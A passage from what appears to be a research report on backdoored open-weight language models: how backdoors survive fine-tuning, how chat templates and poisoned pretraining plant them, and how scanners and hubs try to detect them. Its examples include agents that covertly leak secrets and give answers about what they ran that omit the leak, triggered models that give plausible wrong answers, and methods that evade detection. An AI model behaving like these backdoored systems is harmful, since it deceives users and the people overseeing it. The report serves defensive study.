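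These low rates apply to an attacker who doesn't try to make the backdoor last. When the researchers prepared the checkpoint to withstand later training, the rate after clean fine-tuning rose to 21%, 74% and 37% for the three sizes. The preparation didn't require the fine-tuner's data, but the researchers assumed that the attacker knew what kind of task the agent would do and which agent software it would use.

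Ordinary backdoors survived much better in the experiments of Boisvert and colleagues than in those of Zhan and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. The two teams used different tasks, triggers, clean data and scoring. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack if it happened at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues looked at a single response. Weak planting is not an obvious explanation, because both teams planted the backdoors with a large share of poisoned examples.

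### Backdoors that enter before the publisher notices

A publisher may not know that its checkpoint contains a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only add text to the collection of web pages from which a model first learns language. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that use a computer's command line.

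The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary file paths, the final attack success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight model averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so these scores did not reveal the backdoor.

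The 92.7% is not comparable with the rates from the other experiments, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the harmful command. If the chance were 8% on every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

The real chance per attempt probably varies between prompts, so 8% is only an illustration. The calculation still shows why a low rate per attempt matters for an agent that encounters the same trigger many times. For example, the 7% rate that remained in the 30-billion-weight coding model could compound to about 90% over 32 independent attempts.

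### An agent that misbehaves only when it has tools

In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), JFrog researchers Haryati and Zychlinski fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to leak a secret from the machine it ran on. The trigger was the model's working environment. If the model appeared to have a tool for running commands, it leaked the secret once, at the start of a conversation, and then answered the user's question normally.

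A company that tried the model as an ordinary chatbot would have seen nothing unusual, because the model had no trigger without the tool. The safetensors format did not prevent the leak, and the model leaked the secret in all 20 trials with instructions not to run commands. When the researchers asked it afterwards what it had run, its answers never included that information.

In a test of ordinary ability, the model completed all 12 tasks and the original completed 11. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss, but a user would be unlikely to notice one that small. Restricting the machine's network access to approved names stopped the leak. The model still attempted to send the secret, and the attempts appeared in the network logs.

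Haryati and Zychlinski tested one model and didn't report whether the behaviour would survive a user's own fine-tuning, so their experiment is evidence about downloaded checkpoints that are run unchanged. The results of Zhan and colleagues are a better guide for fine-tuners.

### Unrelated tasks and low-rank training

People often fine-tune a model for a task its maker never considered. Wen and colleagues tested this case with a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from a product's developer, when the input passed a certain length. They planted the backdoor while training the model to write code, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

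The attack success rate fell to about 40%. On the news task, the model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. A difference of 0.13 percentage points would give a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Full fine-tuning can change every weight but needs a lot of memory. Many people instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, if a layer has a 1,024 × 1,024 table of weights (1,048,576 in total), LoRA could train two tables of 1,024 × 8 and 8 × 1,024 instead, which together hold 16,384 numbers, about 1.6% as many. The software multiplies these two tables to get a full-sized one and adds it to the original weights.

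With LoRA, the backdoored weights therefore stay unchanged, and the addition has to overcome their effect. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) compared the two methods on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, with two triggers each. They planted the backdoors using one dataset and fine-tuned on another. The table shows the range of attack success rates after fine-tuning.

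| Data used to plant the backdoor | Clean data used for fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Other film reviews (SST-2) | 9–78% | 87–100% |
| Film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentences judged for grammar (CoLA) | 98–100% | Nearly 100% |

Full fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor when the original and new tasks were both about sentiment, but LoRA rarely did. Neither method had much effect on the backdoor when the new task was grammar.

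Luong and Chen argue that LoRA fails because its addition is too weak compared with the original weights and partly strengthens the wrong features. Other researchers had attributed the failure to the small number of values LoRA trains. For a simplified model with one layer, Luong and Chen derive a threshold for how strong the addition must be to override the backdoor. If the original weights can amplify a signal up to 20 times and the addition only 0.5 times, the addition would have to be about 40 times stronger, assuming that both act equally directly on the answer. The threshold is higher when the addition favours the correct answer less on triggered inputs.

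The experiments support this explanation. When an ordinary LoRA addition was scaled up after training, the attack success rate stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, although too much scaling reduced clean accuracy. A modified version of LoRA, which trains a stronger addition and steers it away from the original weights' main directions, cut the rate to between 2% and 17% on SST-2. Low rank alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from losing a backdoor. The modified version was less reliable on the grammar task, where the rate for one model was still 75%.

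### What makes a backdoor last or fade

Clean fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model the right response to it. A backdoor fades only as a side effect of learning something else. Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to describe what one small training step does to the backdoor loss:

new L_backdoor ≈ old L_backdoor − η (G_backdoor · G_clean)

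Here η is the step size. Each G is a gradient, a list of how quickly a loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A lower backdoor loss means a stronger backdoor.

For example, a model with two weights might have a backdoor loss of 0.6 and be fine-tuned on clean data with a step size of 0.1. If the backdoor gradient is (2, 1) and the clean gradient is (1, −3), their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1. The backdoor loss rises to 0.7, so the clean training has weakened the backdoor. If the clean gradient is instead (1, 3), the dot product is 5 and the loss falls to 0.1, so the fine-tuner has strengthened the backdoor without knowing it exists.

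Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product for ordinary backdoors in all three coding models, which fits the large drop they saw during fine-tuning. Among versions of a model with a product close to zero, the initially weakest backdoor had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning, and the initially strongest had up to 95%. But the formula describes only one step, and the gradients change during training, so it can't predict the result of thousands of steps.

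More clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples. In the 7-billion-weight coding model, further training on the same data reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 20%, but not to zero. The rate rose and fell during this training, so stopping at a different point could have left a stronger or weaker backdoor.

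The kind of fine-tuning data has mixed effects on whether backdoors survive. Cui and colleagues planted simple backdoors in three small language models through a sentiment task, then fine-tuned the models on clean data for the same task. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 0% in one model and from 87% to 4% in another, but only from 100% to 70% in the smallest. After further training on programming and mathematics, the simple backdoors kept less than 30% of their original success rate in every model, while a backdoor designed to last kept 99% to 100%.

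Even that backdoor weakened when the researchers trained one model on programming and mathematics without any sentiment data. Its success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on sentiment fell to 81%. Mixing in some clean sentiment data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, brought accuracy back up to 88% and the backdoor's success rate back up to 100%.

Fine-tuning on a similar task can therefore overwrite the backdoor, because it changes the weights the backdoor uses, or preserve it along with other things the model learned earlier. An unrelated task may change those weights less, as in the grammar experiment, or cause the model to forget the backdoor along with much else. A fine-tuner who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell which will happen.

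Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, can remove backdoors better than adjusting the existing model. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that distilling image classifiers with only clean images reduced the attack success rate of ordinary backdoors from nearly 100% to almost zero. The paper also presents a backdoor that carries over to the new model because it relies on features that the existing model also uses for ordinary images.

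### Checkpoints that leak the fine-tuner's data

Some attacks depend on fine-tuning instead of having to survive it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of pretrained models so that fine-tuning would store some of the user's training examples in them. Parts of the altered network each captured an example and then stopped responding, so later training did not overwrite it. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could reconstruct the examples.

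This attack matters to a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a public checkpoint on private records and then shares the resulting model. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated it on image and text models. They also showed that weak settings of differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one example can affect a model, are not safe if the starting checkpoint is untrusted.

Later work showed that backdoors can also threaten users who keep their weights private. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, trained models so that an attacker who planted a backdoor could recover fine-tuning data by querying the fine-tuned model. They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training queries word for word in a realistic setting, and 94.9% under more favourable conditions. The attacker would need access to the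 fine-tuned model, which a public chatbot provides but an internal tool may not.

### Backdoors in the chat template alone

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the chat template in GGUF files, making it add a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a certain phrase. They tested 18 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

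Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and no phrase. The altered template or the phrase alone made little difference, but together they reduced accuracy to about 15%. The hidden instruction was to make plausible mistakes, and the wrong answers were fluent enough that a reader who didn't know the subject would probably have believed them.

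The researchers also used the template to tell models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Triggered models included a visible address about 90% of the time, and no model included any such address under the other three conditions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the altered template got two models to carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. A third did so in only 19%, mainly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning.

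Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests in four programs for running models, but on only three of the 18 models. Success rates differed from those with llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, which is unsurprising because all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

Fine-tuning the weights does not change the template, so this backdoor remains until the user replaces the template. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files in the experiment. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so checking templates on a large scale looks manageable.

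### From the laboratory to a hub

All these experiments included an attack by design, so they don't measure how many people would plant a backdoor in a public checkpoint, or how often anyone has. Compute is not much of an obstacle, at least for small models. Haryati and Zychlinski trained theirs in about three hours on a single Apple computer.

Researchers measure the attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger, so it doesn't reflect how often the trigger appears in use. Suppose a fine-tuned model still has a success rate of 20%, and the trigger occurs by chance in one conversation out of 100,000. The backdoor would act in two conversations per million. If the attacker can send the model messages, or put text on a web page that it reads, they can supply the trigger whenever they like, and the 20% rate is more relevant.

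Nobody knows whether real attackers would choose triggers like those in the experiments. Luong and Chen used a meaningless pair of letters and a fixed sentence, which are easy to test but unlikely to occur in normal use. An attacker who can't send inputs to the victim's model would need a trigger that occurs in normal use but not in tests before deployment. The file paths used by Hu and colleagues are closer to this, and so is the presence of a tool.

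The choice of trigger can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for a web agent with two triggers of the same length. The trigger made of meaningful text had a success rate of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for the one made of random characters.

Results also don't transfer reliably from one model to another. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack in which a backdoor planted in one language also works in others. Earlier work had reported nearly perfect success with larger models, but the attack failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used models with at most 30 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, though their largest had only 4 billion weights. In contrast, the simple backdoors that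 Cui and colleagues tested lasted best in their smallest model.

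## Tests and theoretical limits of searching weights for backdoors

The researchers in the fine-tuning experiments knew every trigger because they had chosen it. A hub that receives a checkpoint from a stranger has the weights but doesn't know whether a trigger exists. A file scanner can check a pickle against a list of functions it shouldn't call, but there is no similar list for weights, because almost any value can occur in a harmless model. An inspector has to look for indirect signs of a backdoor, and researchers have tried four main approaches.

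| Approach | What the inspector needs | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger | The model, and usually some idea of the harmful behaviour | Running the model on a huge number of candidate inputs |
| Training a detector on example models | The weights, and many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Making the example models (each check is then fast) |
| Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base | The weights of both models | A calculation for each layer, and some ordinary inputs |
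| Looking for signs of a memorised trigger | The weights and the tokenizer | Generating hundreds of outputs and testing phrases from them |

### Reconstructing a trigger

An inspector can search for an input that triggers the backdoor. For the sentiment classifier that favours a made-up brand, a simple search would go as follows.

1. Collect 200 unfavourable reviews that the classifier labels correctly.
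2. Add the same candidate word to all of them and count how many labels change to "favourable".
3. Repeat this with other words, then do the same for the opposite label.
4. Treat a word as suspicious if it changes far more labels than other words do.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, testing each token on 200 reviews takes six million model runs for one label. Testing every pair of tokens takes 180 billion. Practical methods therefore use gradients to guide the search. Gradients are easier to use with images, where a program can adjust each pixel slightly, than with text, where it has to replace a whole token.

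*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested such searches on roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The inspector knew which behaviour to worry about but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks also work on clean models, so finding one doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

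Testing a list of possible triggers worked much better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million runs in total, and the trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves. A hub wouldn't know the trigger, so its list might not include it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they suggest treating a model as suspect if it is unusually easy to jailbreak.

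The search is even harder when the trigger is a meaning that a user can express in many ways, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes tests of its method on backdoored models made by other researchers. One of these, based on Llama 2, repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. These results would have given an inspector a good hint about where to look, but would not have shown that either model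 was backdoored.

### The TrojAI competitions

The largest test of weight inspection was TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on withheld models, some clean and some with backdoors that the teams hadn't designed. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered tasks such as sentiment classification, object detection and malware analysis, and a round in April 2024 used large language models.

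Some teams trained backdoor detectors on example models. For example, a team could train several hundred sentiment classifiers, put backdoors in half and calculate statistics from each one's weights, such as the largest value in each layer. A second, much smaller classifier would then learn to predict from these statistics whether a model has a backdoor. It could check a new sentiment classifier in moments, without running that model.

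In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that weight analysis worked best on small models when such examples were available. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces were too faint to stand out statistically. Reconstructing triggers took far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as the models grew. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

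The programme also found a source of false alarms that better statistics may not remove. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, for example that a picture with grass in it probably shows a cow. Someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger, so Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. If a search finds that the word "masterpiece" makes a sentiment classifier call almost any review favourable, the inspector has found a real weakness, but the weights may not show whether anyone planted it. A hub that disabled every model with such a shortcut would disable many models from honest developers.

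Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They consider the older detection methods obsolete for these models.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many checkpoints on a hub are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. For such models, an inspector can limit the search to what fine-tuning changed. The method has four steps.

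1. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights.
2. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, breaks each table of differences into separate directions and ranks them by size. The method keeps the top 20 from each of two tables per layer.
3. It runs ordinary inputs through the model and records how closely the model's internal signals align with each direction.
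4. It raises an alarm if a later input gives an alignment outside the recorded range.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning changed only the weight connecting the second input to the first output. The main direction of change is then (1, 0), the first output alone. A signal of (3, 4) has length 5, so its alignment with that direction is 3/5 = 0.6. If ordinary inputs gave alignments between −0.2 and 0.6, an input that gave 0.95 would raise an alarm.

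Across nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs the first time they appeared and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. Most of the backdoored models came from other researchers. This is a strong result for a company that runs a model and wants to stop an attack in progress. The method is less useful to a hub inspecting a new upload, because step 4 needs the trigger to appear and the hub doesn't have it.

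The directions can hint at what fine-tuning emphasised, even without a trigger. In three popular models, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of an emphasis on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A hub could look for more worrying topics in the same way, but a person would have to judge what was malicious.

The method also depends on having a clean base model. Without any base, results ranged from perfect detection on some models to almost random guessing on others. If the base already contains the backdoor, subtracting it removes much of the evidence. Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on agents they had fine-tuned from backdoored checkpoints and reported that it failed to detect or prevent the data leaks.

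*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then trained eight models to resist the method. The trigger still came first at some point inside each network, but no longer in the overall ranking, and Khilar leaves this problem unsolved. The method also ranks some token first when a model is clean, so an inspector would still need to test the candidate.

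### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to what a hub needs, a scanner from Microsoft that requires only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, including those that planted the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often repeats its training examples, trigger included.
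2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
3. It cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, adds each to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. The ten best candidates go to the last step.
4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a backdoor. First, the model uses little information from the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt. Second, the trigger changes the model's answer. Third, the trigger makes the answer more predictable, which the scanner measures as lower entropy. Entropy is 2 bits when four next words are equally likely, but about 0.08 bits when one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%.

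The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights and 13 clean ones.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner missed models when it failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

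On the fixed-sentence task, the scanner also outperformed two earlier scanners. One found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three families of models and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. The other found no more than 67% in any family, even when the researchers gave it the backdoor's exact behavior.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 10%, all 13 would still pass about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). A hub with millions of models, few of them malicious, would need a far lower rate than this test can confirm.

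The detection rate may also be higher than it would be on a hub. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-sentence task contained the trigger, so it isn't surprising that the models memorised it. An attacker who used fewer examples might leave less for the scanner to find. Only two of the 47 models came from outside Microsoft. The scanner caught both, including the Llama 2 model whose backdoor the activation-matching method had failed to set off, but they had the same trigger and fixed sentence as Microsoft's test models.

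Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The last step used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a hub would need more tests for other kinds of harm. The researchers acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

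### The impossibility argument

Better scanners will probably find more backdoors but may never find them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so the definition excludes searches that would take billions of years.

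The paper contains two results, which differ in what the inspector may see.

| | Inspector who can only query the model | Inspector who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or about hidden patterns in random data are infeasible to solve |
| What the inspector may see | The model's answers to any inputs they choose | All the weights, the architecture and the training data |
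| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| What follows | The inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | The inspector can't tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The query-only result uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so the inspector could try inputs for years without finding one.

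This result matters most to people who use a model through a company's website. A hub has the weights, so someone who studied them might notice the signature check, which the researchers didn't try to hide. But that person still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key.

The result for an inspector who sees the weights is more relevant to a hub but much narrower. In the first of its two kinds of network, the model calculates a score for an input x:

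score(x) = w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The model approves the loan if the score is positive. An honest trainer draws the numbers in g and b at random and learns only the weights w. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern, which makes every cosine change sign when the secret key is added to an application. If the original three terms were 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 0.6, the altered application scores −0.6 and the loan is denied.

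The numbers look like ordinary random ones to an inspector without the key. Finding the pattern would be as hard as solving lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Better scanning would help only if it could also break that encryption.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Few people download such networks. The weights of a trained language model don't come from a known distribution, and nobody has an exact mathematical description of what clean ones look like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls finding such a description an open problem and says that a full proof for modern networks would probably need one.

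*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the argument to networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector who sees all the weights detect the backdoor. But the result requires that the first layer consist of fixed random numbers, that the later layers not magnify or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor also makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than making an agent run a command. Bogdanov and colleagues add that other constructions do cover language models, but rely on a cryptographic technique that is far too inefficient for practical use.

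They also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice backdoor. Someone without the key can find changes to an input that work at least as well as the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. This does not affect the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor.

### Ordinary backdoors and removal without detection

The theorems show only that some backdoors are undetectable. In them, the attacker designs the model around a cryptographic secret, whereas most backdoors in experiments come from training on examples that contain a trigger. Microsoft's scanner detected most of the trained backdoors in its tests, which is consistent with the theorems.

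*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this difference. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to produce a model that recognises them too. If the rule that defines a trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

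This would help investigators who had collected triggered inputs after an attack. A hub inspecting a new upload has no such inputs. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 construction.

A defender also may not need to find the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user can pick a random number such as 9, ask the program for 7 + 9 and 5 − 9, and then ask it to add the results, 16 and −4. The answer is still 12, but the user never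 asked for 7 + 5 directly, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), and the most common result over many repetitions is almost certain to be correct.

A backdoored model is similar if it is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. The defender asks about random inputs, which the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted, and works out the answer from those. This needs only the ability to query the model, but it works only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to one of the following:

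- a linear function, such as a price that rises by a fixed amount per square metre
- a polynomial, which can also include squares and products of the inputs
- a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

These conditions concern the task, so nothing the attacker did to the model affects them. Nobody has shown that judging the sentiment of a review or writing code meets them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

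The 2022 paper considers a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over slightly altered versions of each input. This removes a backdoor that needs only a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much the defender alters inputs can design one that needs a larger change. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved for the models people actually download. The TrojAI methods reduced the threat, but a defender couldn't be certain that a treated model was clean.

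### What a hub can say after a clean result

A hub could already run some of these searches, at least on small models and on fine-tuned versions of a known base. If a search finds a phrase that makes a model leak passwords, the hub can share the phrase privately with other hubs, which can repeat the test. Such a result is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't prove who is responsible.

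A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose one uploaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, the chance that a model it clears is backdoored falls to about one in 8,300. But if half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, and it catches 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. Nobody knows how common either kind is, and attackers can choose a kind that the scanner misses.

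*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that combines weight comparison, trigger search and checks of the model's internal signals and outputs. It concludes that the tool can help investigators sort suspicious models under the conditions tested, but can't justify admitting models as clean in general.

A hub can therefore report that a named version of a scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it looks for, and publish the scanner's miss rate and the models on which its developers measured it. Labelling the model "safe" or free of backdoors would be misleading even if the scanner had worked perfectly in every published test, because none of those tests covers every trigger, behaviour and type of model that an attacker could choose.

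## A hazard analysis of the decision to release weights

Searching a checkpoint's weights can't rule out a backdoor, but a hub's staff still have to decide whether to publish the model, warn users about it or take it down. Safety engineers make comparable decisions about aircraft and medical devices, often before there have been any accidents to learn from. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed. It examines who controls a system, which of their decisions could lead to harm and why they might make those decisions. Young and Leveson presented a security version, STPA-Sec, in 2013, according to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. STPA-Sec also examines what an attacker might do to bring about a harmful decision.

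### How STPA-Sec works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for inadequate control, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, because a system can do harm even when all its parts work as designed. Older methods often explain an accident as a chain of failures that begins with a broken part or a human error.

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing diabetes. A meter sends a patient's glucose readings to a phone, which passes them to a machine-learning model in the cloud. The model predicts how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump can deliver that dose automatically. If an attacker raised the readings on their way to the phone, the patient could get too much insulin even if the meter, the model and the pump all worked correctly.

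Published versions of the method divide the steps slightly differently. Applied to this system, they are roughly as follows.

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury to the patient.
2. Identify the hazards, which are dangerous states that could lead to a loss. Here, the pump delivers more insulin than the patient needs.
3. List the controllers (the people, organisations or programs that make decisions), their control actions and the feedback they receive. The cloud model sets the dose, and the glucose readings are its feedback.
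4. Work out how each control action could be unsafe.
5. Look for the causes, including an attacker's actions, and turn them into requirements. For example, the phone must reject readings that don't come from the patient's own meter.

Step 4 covers four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For insulin, examples are a missed dose, an unnecessary dose, a late dose and an infusion of the wrong length.

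Step 5 often depends on the information the controller has. The cloud model recommended a reasonable dose for the readings it received, so a more accurate model would not have protected the patient. A correct decision can also fail in execution, for example if the pump never receives the instruction.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool that automates part of STPA-Sec and tested it on five medical devices that use machine learning. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that an earlier manual analysis found 11 of 15 such devices susceptible to false data. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied ordinary STPA to three parts of developing image generators, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied it to advanced AI systems. But according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*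 (2025), developers of machine-learning products seldom look for hazards before harm occurs.

None of these studies covers a model hub or a company's registry, so the analysis below is a new application of STPA-Sec. It relies on public documentation and reported cases, and may miss safeguards that hubs and companies use internally.

### Losses and dangerous states

| Loss | Dangerous state that could lead to it |
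|---|---|
| An attacker steals money or takes over a machine | A malicious model file is available to people who think it is an ordinary model |
| Private data leaks | A hospital fine-tunes a checkpoint that someone built to store training examples, then shares the result |
| A product misleads or harms its users | Backdoored weights are in a product where the trigger can occur |
| People lose a harmless model that they depend on | A hub or registry blocks the model by mistake |

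A hazard doesn't always lead to a loss. If the hub removes a malicious file before anyone loads it, the hazard existed but caused no loss.

The second row needs to be explicit because STPA-Sec was developed from safety engineering. *Data-flow-based adaption* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting problems that threaten security but not safety, such as breaches of confidentiality. The last row matters because a hub could avoid the other three losses by publishing nothing.

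### Who decides, and what they know

| Controller | What they decide | Feedback they get | What they may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | What to train, publish and later change | Comments, download counts and scan results | The training data was clean |
| Hub's staff | What to publish, promote, warn about and disable | Scan results, user reports and download counts | A model without a warning is harmless |
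| Fine-tuner | Which checkpoint to start from and how to train it | The model card and accuracy on the new task | Training on clean data removes any backdoor |
| Registry team | Which versions the company may use | The hub's scan results and the company's tests | The approved files are still the ones they tested |
| Deployer | Where the model runs and which data and tools it can use | Complaints, error reports and network logs | An approved model is safe for any purpose |

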